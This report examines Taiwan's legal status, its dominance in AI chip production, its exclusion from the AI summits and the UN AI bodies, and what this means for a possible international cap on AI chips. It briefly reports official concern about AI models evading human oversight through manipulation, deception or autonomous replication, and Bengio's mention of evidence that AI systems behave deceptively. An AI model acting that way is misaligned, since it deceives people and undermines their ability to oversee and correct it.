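# Taiwan, the International AI Summits and Its AI Basic Act: Official Views on Advanced AI and Routes into a Limit on AI Chip Output

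## Taiwan's legal position and why AI chip limits depend on it

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the coast of China. Its elected government is officially called the Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island but has never governed it. Most countries have no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and it has had no seat in the United Nations since 1971. Yet its factories make most of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models.

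Taiwan's legal position matters for proposals to limit AI hardware. Some people who worry about advanced AI risk (danger from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as loss of human control or large-scale misuse) want governments to restrict AI accelerators, the chips built for training or running large AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre processors. A chip cap is a proposed international limit on how many AI accelerators manufacturers may make in a given period. No such limit exists, though researchers have published designs for one. Governments have discussed the dangers of AI at a series of international summits since 2023, and Taiwan's government has signed none of the declarations. A chip cap would presumably take the form of a treaty, so it would depend heavily on how a treaty could apply to Taiwan.

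### Resolution 2758

The ROC was a founding member of the UN and held China's seat there, including the permanent place on the Security Council. In 1949 it lost a civil war to the Communists and moved to Taiwan, but it kept the seat for another 22 years. It lost the seat on 25 October 1971, when the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, *Restoration of the lawful rights of the People's Republic of China* (1971), by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions.

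In this very short resolution, the Assembly restored "all its rights" to the PRC, accepted the PRC's delegates as China's "only legitimate representatives" at the UN, and expelled the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek, then the ROC's president, from the UN and its related organisations. The text does not contain the word "Taiwan", or anything about where China's borders run or who speaks for the people living on the island.

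Beijing reads Resolution 2758 more broadly. In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the vote settled the representation of the whole of China, "including Taiwan", once and for all. It reasons that China was the same state before and after 1949, and that the new government replaced the old one and so inherited all of China's territory, including Taiwan, and all of its rights in the UN. The ministry also explains why the resolution does not mention Taiwan. It argues that the ROC government had lost its authority in 1949, so naming that government, or referring to the expulsion of "the Taiwan authorities", would have conceded that a separate entity existed. The ministry also points to an American draft that would have seated both governments. The Assembly passed Resolution 2758 first and never voted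 on the American draft, which Beijing takes as the defeat of any "two Chinas" arrangement.

However, nobody voted on that draft, so it is weak evidence of what the delegates thought. The larger claim also has a legal difficulty, which Jacques deLisle, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, explained in a February 2025 talk. China was already a UN member, so the delegates in 1971 were choosing which government would represent it. Admitting or removing a member state requires a separate procedure involving the Security Council, and nobody invoked that procedure. The UN also has no power to settle territorial disputes, and its own lawyers have held since 1950 that each member decides for itself which states to recognise. DeLisle argues that the Assembly would have exceeded its powers if it had tried to decide Taiwan's status.

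Taipei's position is close to his. When Beijing published its paper, Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of China nor gives the PRC a right to represent it in the UN (Taipei Times, 2025). A year earlier, the ministry had told reporters that neither the ROC nor the PRC is subordinate to the other (Taipei Times, 2024). Vice Foreign Minister Ger Baushuan made the same point about the resolution's text on 1 September 2026, as he opened the government's annual campaign for a place in the UN system (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion*, 2026).

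The United States shares this narrow reading of the text without endorsing Taipei's claim to statehood. Congress objected to Beijing's interpretation in the findings of the Taiwan Enhanced Resilience Act of 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for American legislators, Chinese diplomats cite Resolution 2758 to oppose Taiwan's presence in UN bodies, even as an observer. They have also persuaded other governments to cite it when breaking off relations with Taipei or expelling Taiwan from organisations outside the UN. The Central American Parliament, which has no connection with the UN, ended Taiwan's observer status on that basis in 2023. Negotiating a chip cap outside the UN would therefore not prevent the resolution from being used against Taiwan's participation.

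The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, uses language much closer to Beijing's. Its Office of Legal Affairs has written that the UN considers Taiwan a province of China "with no separate status", and in 2010 it called the island an integral part of the PRC "for all purposes". DeLisle thinks these memoranda are weaker than they sound because they arose from minor disputes. One concerned a human-rights report in which Nauru, then an ally of Taipei, had thanked the ROC for its help, and the lawyers concluded that a member state may use whatever name it likes in its own documents. The 2010 memorandum was about whether someone could use an ROC passport to enter a meeting on the UN women's rights convention. Still, in November 2025 the Secretary-General's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, said that the UN's position rests on Resolution 2758 and that its terminology has not changed,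 according to *UN reiterates one-China position after Japan PM's Taiwan remarks* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN.

Taipei and deLisle have the better case on the wording of Resolution 2758, but the Secretariat's officials control access to the UN and handle its paperwork. In 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that, in light of the resolution, the UN could not legally receive an application for Taiwan's membership. The Secretariat gave much the same answer when Taiwan tried to join the women's rights convention.

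### One principle and many policies

Beijing's one-China *principle* holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government. A one-China *policy* is another government's position on those claims, and many governments do not accept all three. The United States has recognised the PRC as the sole legal government of China since 1 January 1979. On whether Taiwan belongs to China, it has "acknowledged" Beijing's view without adopting it, and deLisle described the official American position in 2025 as agnostic.

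The number of governments that accept the full principle is disputed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 183 countries that have relations with Beijing "on the basis of the one-China principle", a description deLisle calls exaggerated. Katherine Wilhelm, who moderated his talk, cited a lower figure from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that 119 states back China's claim to sovereignty over Taiwan and that about 70 of those also endorse "all efforts" at unification. Even by that lower count, most governments that could join a worldwide chip treaty are on record that Taiwan is Chinese territory, and few of them could easily sign a text that listed Taiwan as a party in its own right.

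DeLisle does not think other states can change Taiwan's legal status by declaring a position on it. Most lawyers now hold that a state exists if it has a territory, a population, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, whether or not others recognise it. He concedes that the declarations have a cumulative effect, since each one makes formal dealings with Taipei a little harder. The capacity for such dealings is the criterion on which Taiwan's claim is weakest.

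### What Taiwan can sign

Taiwan makes treaties with the states that recognise it, which numbered about a dozen in early 2025. It deals with other governments through offices that do the job of embassies under another name. The most important pair handles relations with the United States. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation, conducts US dealings with Taiwan under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) is its Taiwanese counterpart. The two offices sign agreements, and each government then carries them out under its own law. In June 2023, for instance, they signed a trade agreement, and Congress passed an act to approve it.

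The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes expanding cooperation between the United States and Taiwan on AI and semiconductors, and argues that it strengthens the American interest in Taiwan's security. The two governments therefore already have a working channel for agreements about chips, though it includes no other governments.

Taiwan has more difficulty joining treaties among many governments, often for administrative reasons. Every such treaty has a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original text and receives each country's papers when it joins. For most large modern treaties, the depositary is the UN Secretary-General. The UN's handbook on the closing clauses of treaties describes two common ways of defining who may join, and Taiwan qualifies under neither. The "Vienna formula" opens a treaty to members of the UN or its specialised agencies and to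 a few other categories of state. The "all States" formula is worded more broadly, but the Secretary-General must determine which entities count as states, and he follows the General Assembly's practice.

The outcome for Taiwan can differ when a treaty has a different depositary. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, has three depositary governments: the United States, Britain and Russia (originally the Soviet Union). The ROC signed it in August 1963 and ratified it in May 1964. The United States kept the entry when it switched recognition to Beijing in 1979. Its record, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reproduces, notes that the authorities on Taiwan state they will continue to abide by the treaty. Taiwan joined before 1971, and a new treaty could not repeat that circumstance. But the case shows that a depositary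 government can keep a record of Taiwan's commitment while recognising Beijing.

### What a treaty can require of a government outside it

A treaty does not bind a government that has not joined it, called a non-party, unless that government consents. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out this rule for states. Article 35 adds that a non-party state takes on a duty only if the treaty's parties intend this and the state expressly accepts the duty in writing.

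Both articles refer to "states", which leaves open whether the rule protects Taiwan. If Taiwan is part of the PRC, as Beijing claims, China's signature on a chip cap would normally cover Taiwan's factories too, because Article 29 applies a treaty to each party's whole territory unless otherwise agreed. But Chinese officials cannot inspect those factories, license them or fine their owners, and Taipei would reject any duty that Beijing accepted on its behalf. If Taiwan is a state, or close enough to one for the rule to apply, the cap would not bind it until it agreed. In either case, the factories will keep producing chips unless Taiwan's own government acts, so a cap needs its consent in practice. The written acceptance in Article 35 is also a useful model, because it is a way to take on a duty without becoming a party to the treaty.

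### Where the chips come from

Companies such as Nvidia design accelerators but have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finished processor, or logic die, then needs packaging. For accelerators this usually means mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so that data can move between them fast enough. The leading technique is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC)'s CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

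TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank in Washington. Focus Taiwan, citing the research firm TrendForce, reported that TSMC's share of all foundry sales, including older kinds of chip, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

These numbers are for TSMC as a company, and some of its production is now abroad. TSMC first committed US$65 billion to its American plants and added a further US$100 billion in 2025, according to a King's College London commentary, which also stresses that Taiwan's manufacturing ecosystem is hard to copy. Taiwan's own share must therefore be somewhat lower than TSMC's, unless other firms in Taiwan make up the difference. An older forecast suggests how large the gap might be. In 2023 TrendForce expected new plants elsewhere to cut Taiwan's share by 14 percentage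 points, to 66 percent in 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2023). That figure seems to refer to advanced capacity, because TrendForce put Taiwan's share of the entire foundry market at only 47 percent at the time.

Packaging may matter more than any of this. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Most advanced wafers went into other products, such as phones, so an inspector enforcing a cap would learn more by counting CoWoS packages, almost all of which go into accelerators. Epoch's percentages don't show where the packaging was done, but TSMC has concentrated that work in Taiwan. The first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona plant, which Nvidia presented in October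 2025, still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

### A cap without Taiwan

Imagine a world that makes 100 accelerators a year, 90 of them in Taiwan. If the other producing countries all joined a cap and halved their combined output from 10 to 5, world output would fall by only 5 percent. Taiwan could cancel that reduction by making 5 more, an increase of under 6 percent in its own output. TSMC's total sales grew by 12.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, though that is growth in dollars and includes phone chips.

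Ninety percent is probably too high for the share produced on the island itself, and TrendForce's figure is 66 percent. At that share, if the other producers halved their output, the world total would fall to 83 percent of its current level, and Taiwan would have to expand by about a quarter to make up the loss. That would take longer than if its share were 90 percent, but customers turned away elsewhere would be willing to pay for it. If Taiwan's share is *s* and the other producers cut their output by a fraction *c*, the world total falls by a fraction *c* × (1 − *s*), provided Taiwan does not expand.

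This arithmetic assumes that each government limits only the factories on its own soil, but other governments could also limit Taiwan's production from outside. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Netherlands, its largest AI customers are American, and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korean companies. If the Dutch, American and South Korean governments restricted what their firms sold to TSMC or ordered from it, they could hold down its output without the Taiwanese government's signature. They would be coercing a partner, though, and would still need someone inside the Taiwanese plants to count the chips produced.

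## Who was invited to the AI summits, and how Taiwanese people took part

Governments would have to agree on a cap on AI chips before anyone counted chips inside Taiwanese plants. So far they have discussed the dangers of advanced AI mainly at four summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The summits are not UN meetings and have no charter or fixed membership, so each host decides whom to invite and could in principle invite Taiwan without asking the UN Secretariat.

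A government can take part in a summit without signing its declaration. China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign, and the United States and Britain attended in Paris but refused to sign. Each had a government seat, meaning a place for someone who represents a government. Other people attend or speak only as individuals, as Taiwanese people did in Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit | Host | Countries attending | Countries signing | China |
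|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 and the EU | 28 and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | Attended and signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | At least 28 and the EU | Leaders: 10 and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 90 | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | Attended and signed |
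| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | About 118 | 90, the EU and a UN agency | Signed |

### The guest lists and the signatures

The British government capped attendance at the first summit at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The briefing describes the guests as countries with more advanced AI capabilities. The British list of countries represented at the meeting, published with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 28 countries and the European Union. It includes China but not Taiwan, so Taiwan had no government seat at Bletchley and did not sign the declaration.

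The British organisers cannot have made AI capability a strict requirement for an invitation. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley, though none of them builds leading AI models or makes the chips that run them. If the organisers had chosen countries only by their importance to AI, they would have found it hard to leave out Taiwan.

South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit together. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The ten countries were the G7 members (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The British government published their names in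 the declaration's annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

China signed neither text, but the British government reported in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul in person and joined the second day's discussions on AI safety. Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to it. Taiwan is on neither list.

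Sixteen AI companies made a separate set of promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most capable models. The UK government described the companies as coming from "across the globe", including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, but none was Taiwanese. This probably has more to do with business than with diplomacy, because the commitments were written for companies that develop large models, and Taiwan's biggest technology firms mostly make hardware for other companies' models.

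France took the opposite approach to Britain and invited as widely as it could. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Australia's industry department wrote in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that Australia had joined "over 90 other countries" there. The two figures may measure different things, because a participant from a country does not necessarily represent its government. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, according to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary by the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group.

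Published counts of the Paris signatories differ. The Élysée, the French president's office, listed 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 names in English. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported 61 countries. *AI Action Summit* (2025), on the digital policy website Digital Watch, lists 73 entries, but it counts Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia and adds 13 institutions, among them the OECD, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The host's list is the best authority on which governments signed. Its French and English versions both include China but not Taiwan.

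India's IT ministry ran the New Delhi summit through its IndiaAI Mission, according to Digital India (2026), a government programme. Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining after the summit closed. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the number to 91 three days later, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia seems to have been the last to join. A copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has only 89 names and must date from between the counts of 88 and 91, since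 it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia. China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration. Taiwan is not on any of these lists either.

About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so more than two dozen did not sign. From Seoul onwards, therefore, a missing signature does not prove that a government had no seat. Taiwan still almost certainly had no seat at the later three summits. Beijing would very likely have protested if a Taiwanese minister had sat in a plenary with a Chinese vice-premier. Taiwanese officials would also have had good reason to publicise a government seat in New Delhi, but they mentioned only experts.

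### Why Taiwan was left out

The four hosts' declarations and lists give no reason for any government's absence. Taiwan was probably left out because the hosts were following their one-China policies and wanted Beijing to attend. This inference had become fairly strong by the time of the Paris summit.

The size of the Bletchley summit could alone explain Taiwan's absence. Britain had room for about 30 countries and left out most of the world, including Sweden, Norway and Poland. The leaders' session in Seoul was smaller still and had no Chinese signatory. In their declaration, published by the UK government, the leaders called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", which Taiwan's elected government could have signed without difficulty. But Chinese officials took part in the summit's second day, so the hosts still had a reason to avoid offending them, and a group of ten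 leaves out nearly everyone. Taiwan's absence from the leaders' session is therefore only weak evidence that the hosts left it out by habit, whether or not China took part.

By the Paris and New Delhi summits, limited space no longer kept the hosts from including more governments. Monaco, Malta and Djibouti signed in Paris, and Bhutan and the Seychelles signed in New Delhi. Taiwan has more people than all five combined, and its factories make most AI processors. Neither population nor relevance to AI can explain why these governments were on the lists and Taiwan's was not, and its disputed status is the one obvious difference.

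Recognition by some of the signatories did not help Taiwan either. The Vatican, which has diplomatic relations with Taipei rather than Beijing, signed in Paris alongside China. Guatemala and Paraguay, which also recognise Taipei, endorsed the New Delhi text. These states may have raised Taiwan's absence in private, but they did not make its inclusion a condition of signing.

Taiwan faced no legal obstacle comparable to those at the UN. The summit declarations are not treaties, so the hosts could have let Taiwan sign without deciding whether it was a state. They had also included bodies that are not states. A note below the Bletchley Declaration defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, which covers the EU. If Digital Watch's longer list for Paris is accurate, universities, consumer groups and at least one company also signed the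 Paris statement. In that case, a Taiwanese research institute could have signed on the same basis as Sciences Po, without anyone taking a position on Taiwan's sovereignty.

A host who wanted to include Taiwan would therefore mainly have had to persuade Beijing to accept it, or hold the meeting without China. For a meeting that produces a general statement, most hosts would presumably choose China over Taiwan and lose little, since the principles would be the same whether or not Taiwan signed. Negotiators of a cap on chip output would face a harder choice, because they would need consent from both Beijing and Taipei.

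### Taiwanese speakers in Paris and New Delhi

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister who was then Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large, spoke in Paris during the summit. What this shows about Taiwan's standing depends on which part of the week's programme she spoke in. According to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, the summit opened on 10 February with a forum in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall, for governments, businesses, civil society, researchers, artists and journalists. The heads of state and government met in a plenary session on 11 February. More than 100 events also took place that day "in the margins of the Summit", including a business day at Station F, a centre for start-up companies, and events on AI and democracy at the École Normale.

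Tang is best known for work on digital democracy, so the talk was probably at one of these side events. A place on the forum's stage would have been more prominent, but it would not have been a government seat either, because the forum was open to people who represented only themselves or their employers. Only the leaders' plenary was reserved for governments. Tang held a Taiwanese government title, and listeners may well have taken the talk as Taiwan's view, but the French organisers could invite a well-known speaker without seating a delegation or printing a country's name.

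A year later a group went to New Delhi. Mumin Chen, who heads the Taipei Economic and Cultural Centre in India, Taiwan's embassy there in all but name, said that four experts had come and that they would "also serve as panellists". Chen was speaking to the Indian news agency ANI, whose report appeared as Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan-India AI partnership driven by semiconductor investments* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India* (2026) named three of the experts:

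- Liu Ching-yi, a professor at National Taiwan University and vice chair of the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence.
- Chen Ling-jyh, chief executive of the Taiwan AI Academy.
- Hsia Yun, a researcher at the National Institute of Cyber Security.

Their presence was closer to official than Tang's in Paris. Mumin Chen called them a "Taiwanese delegation", and Focus Taiwan wrote that Taiwan was "sending representatives". Both have an interest in Taiwan's visibility, however, and neither claimed that anyone took part in the New Delhi summit on behalf of the government. Chen was the only person in these reports who clearly represented the government, and he gave his interview on the sidelines of the summit.

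*India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), published by India's government press office, lists thirteen country pavilions at the exhibition beside the summit, including those of Australia, Japan and Tajikistan and a shared African pavilion. Taiwan had none, but neither did China or the United States, so the list is little evidence of who was invited to the summit.

The Taiwanese visitors said little to reporters about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Focus Taiwan, Liu admired Indian companies for building language models that handle 20 to 30 dialects, and thought Taiwan should do similar work to protect its own linguistic diversity. Chen Ling-jyh suggested government services that use AI in Mandarin, Hakka, Hoklo and Taiwan's Indigenous languages. Mumin Chen talked mostly about Taiwanese investment in India's chip industry. Hsia came closest to discussing the dangers, saying that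 international cooperation on AI safety and governance was continuing and that Taiwan should be more deeply involved.

Liu also said that Taiwan should use its strength in chips to gain "more of a say" in international AI cooperation. There is little sign of this at the summits so far. Taiwan had no seat at Bletchley or the next three summits, even though TSMC was already making the leading AI processors when Britain sent out the Bletchley invitations. But none of the four summits tried to limit what Taiwan makes.

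### What a signature records

Taiwan could not sign the summit declarations, but its government's views on advanced AI may still be on record elsewhere. There are several reasons to doubt that signatures are a good record of what governments think.

A joint declaration is limited evidence of any one government's views. At Bletchley, the signatories, including the United States, China, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and of problems in keeping AI under control and aligned with human intentions. A reader can infer that each government could accept this warning, but not which ones pressed for it, tried to soften it, or cared mainly about being at the first summit.

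The same governments then signed very different texts. In Seoul, ministers went further than they had at Bletchley by agreeing that severe risks could arise if a model helped someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through "manipulation and deception or autonomous replication and adaptation". They also set out to develop shared thresholds for such risks. In Paris, the signatories gave safety one short paragraph. They praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing AI's effects on information integrity.

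The New Delhi text is milder still. Its security section recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short document, and the signatories only "take note" of most of the projects it describes. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

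Japan signed all of these, though the texts expressed alarm about catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024, little concern in 2025 and none in 2026. The hosts probably changed the subject and the invited governments signed the texts they were given, so the signatures are weak evidence of what Japan's government thought about the risk.

Officials may also settle a government's signature before the summit has begun. The EU's member states approved the Paris statement by written procedure, a vote by correspondence. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the vote ended on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, and every delegation voted to endorse the statement as a non-binding instrument. Nor does a signature reliably show that a government attended, since New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after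 a summit at which it was not represented.

A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature. When the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, observers learned that both governments objected to something in the text or in the exercise. The 58 signatures did not show whether any signatory had objections. But a missing signature is informative only if the government had the chance to sign. China's missing signature in Seoul is already hard to interpret, because its officials took part in the safety discussions and the British press release contains no explanation for why they did not sign. Taiwan's missing signatures reveal nothing about its views, because it was most likely never asked to sign.

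However, exclusion may have left Taipei with fewer occasions to form and publish an official view of catastrophic risk, even though a signature itself would have recorded very little. Officials who are invited to sign have to settle on a position by a fixed date. Someone in each EU government had to read the Paris statement and decide whether it was acceptable, and Australia's industry department then explained to the public what the country had signed. Taiwan's ministries have not had to do this for any of the four declarations.

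Taiwan could create such an occasion for itself. The declarations are public and non-binding, so its government could announce that it accepts the Bletchley text and intends to act on it. Britain would not have to add Taiwan to the list, as it did New Zealand. The announcement would be better evidence of Taipei's position than a signature, because Taiwanese officials would have chosen the text and could add their own reasons and reservations.

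A unilateral statement would give Taiwan no part in writing the next text. At Bletchley the governments also resolved to support an international network of research on AI safety, and in Seoul the leaders of the smaller group affirmed closer cooperation on safety science. This work continues between summits through expert reports and government safety institutes. Absence from such meetings matters more as the documents become more precise. Taipei lost little by not helping to draft text in which the word "voluntary" appears ten times, but the drafters of a chip cap would have to define an accelerator, choose a baseline year and divide up the permitted output, and nearly all of those choices would affect Taiwan most.

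## UN bodies, expert panels and the forums where Taiwan has a place

Between summits, governments and scientists discuss AI in standing bodies. A summit host can leave Taiwan out without explanation, but most standing bodies have written rules about who can join. Very little in the rules of the UN's two new AI bodies formally prevents Taiwan from taking part.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with civilian AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who report to it. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus, sets the rules for both.

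The resolution opens the Dialogue to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders". It does not define "Governments" or limit the word to UN members, so Taiwan's government arguably qualifies. UN staff seem to read the word more narrowly, since the United Nations' *FAQ* describes the Dialogue as a way to advance cooperation "among all UN Member States", alongside people from universities, industry, civil society and the technical community. The Secretariat regards Taiwan as a province of China, so it would presumably treat Beijing's delegation as representing Taiwan. The UN's practice since 1971 is therefore a bigger obstacle to a Taiwanese government seat than anything in this resolution.

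The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table" (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). Taiwan's government was almost certainly not represented.

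Taiwanese researchers and companies have a better claim, because they clearly fit the phrase "all relevant stakeholders". The organisers consulted for six months before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Someone in Taipei could have sent one without needing anyone's permission. Attending in person is harder because even a private visitor from Taiwan may depend on how officials at the entrance apply the UN's position, as the 2010 dispute over an ROC passport showed.

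Taiwan probably lost little by missing the first Dialogue, at least on advanced AI risk. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! found that governments' statements in Geneva offered very little on where states might work to stop AI development from threatening peace or security. According to the blog, universal access to the technology was the one recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported that Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, called the risks "very real" but also warned governments not to "stop the innovation".

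The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could matter more. Its co-chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both AI bodies. Stakeholders may contribute, but only governments will negotiate. If chip production came up, TSMC could submit a paper, but Taiwan's ministers could not join the negotiations.

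A chip cap is unlikely to begin there, however. The UN describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body", and the United States objects to its existence. In February 2026 the American delegate called the Dialogue and the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. An agreement on AI accelerators without the United States would leave out the government with the most influence over the companies that design them.

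### The UN's scientific panel

The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so governments hold no seats. Candidates applied directly, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required them to fill in a form and email a CV by 31 October 2025. The call did not require candidates to come from a UN member state, and the UN later described it as open to "all countries and regions". More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

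The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each expert by country. Two are under the People's Republic of China: Haitao Song, an AI expert who also works on policy, and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Nobody is under Taiwan. On its own, this absence is weak evidence of exclusion. About one applicant in 65 succeeded, and the members come from 37 countries, so more than a hundred countries had applicants but got no member. The Netherlands, another country important to chipmaking, has no one on the Panel either. It is also possible that no strong candidate from Taiwan applied.

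But one of the selection rules, combined with the UN's view of Taiwan, works against Taiwanese candidates. The Assembly allowed no more than two members "of the same nationality or affiliation". If UN officials count a citizen of Taiwan as Chinese, that person competes with everyone in the PRC for two places, both of which Song and Wang hold until February 2029. The resolution does not explain how officials should determine nationality, but it is fairly safe to infer from the Secretariat's general position that they would count Taiwanese citizens as Chinese.

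Where a candidate works seems to matter less. The UN lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, though she teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and Alvitta Ottley under Saint Kitts and Nevis, though she is at Washington University in St. Louis. A Taiwan-born scientist with American citizenship could presumably have applied as an American. Selecting that scientist would put Taiwanese expertise on the Panel but would not improve Taiwan's standing.

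Taipei has two further disadvantages. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", and Taiwan's government cannot make one. The list then had to pass the General Assembly, where any member can object to a name. Ukraine abstained over the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, saying he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Beijing could have objected much more forcefully to a candidate listed under "Taiwan", and whoever drew up the list would have known this. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list. Paraguay recognises Taipei, but the UN's summary of the debate does not connect its vote with Taiwan.

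A Taiwanese expert could still help the Panel without joining it. The resolution lets members set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts", and it doesn't limit those experts by nationality. If the Panel studied how governments might count or restrict AI chips, its members could ask a packaging engineer in Taiwan how chips are packaged, without a vote by the Assembly.

The Panel has also expressed more concern about advanced AI risk than the governments have. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says the Panel presented its first report at the Geneva Dialogue after three months' work. In a release that China Daily (2026) quoted shortly before the meeting, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He said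 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Bengio was speaking for himself, and the other 39 members may not all agree. Still, UN officials have no power to approve or soften the Panel's findings, so its reports are a better guide to what scientists think than most texts that governments negotiate.

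### The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit. It is the closest governments have come to a common scientific account of advanced AI risk, including loss of control. Its advisory panel is chosen differently from the UN's. According to the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), it consists of nominees from the 30 nations Britain invited to Bletchley, together with the UN and the EU.

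Under that rule Taiwan could not nominate anyone, because it was not among the governments at Bletchley. Britain's guest list for a two-day meeting therefore determined which governments could nominate people to a continuing scientific project. The rule is not based on any treaty or UN resolution, and the governments that sponsor the report could add a Taiwanese nominee at any time. They would have to consider Beijing's reaction, since China was also at Bletchley.

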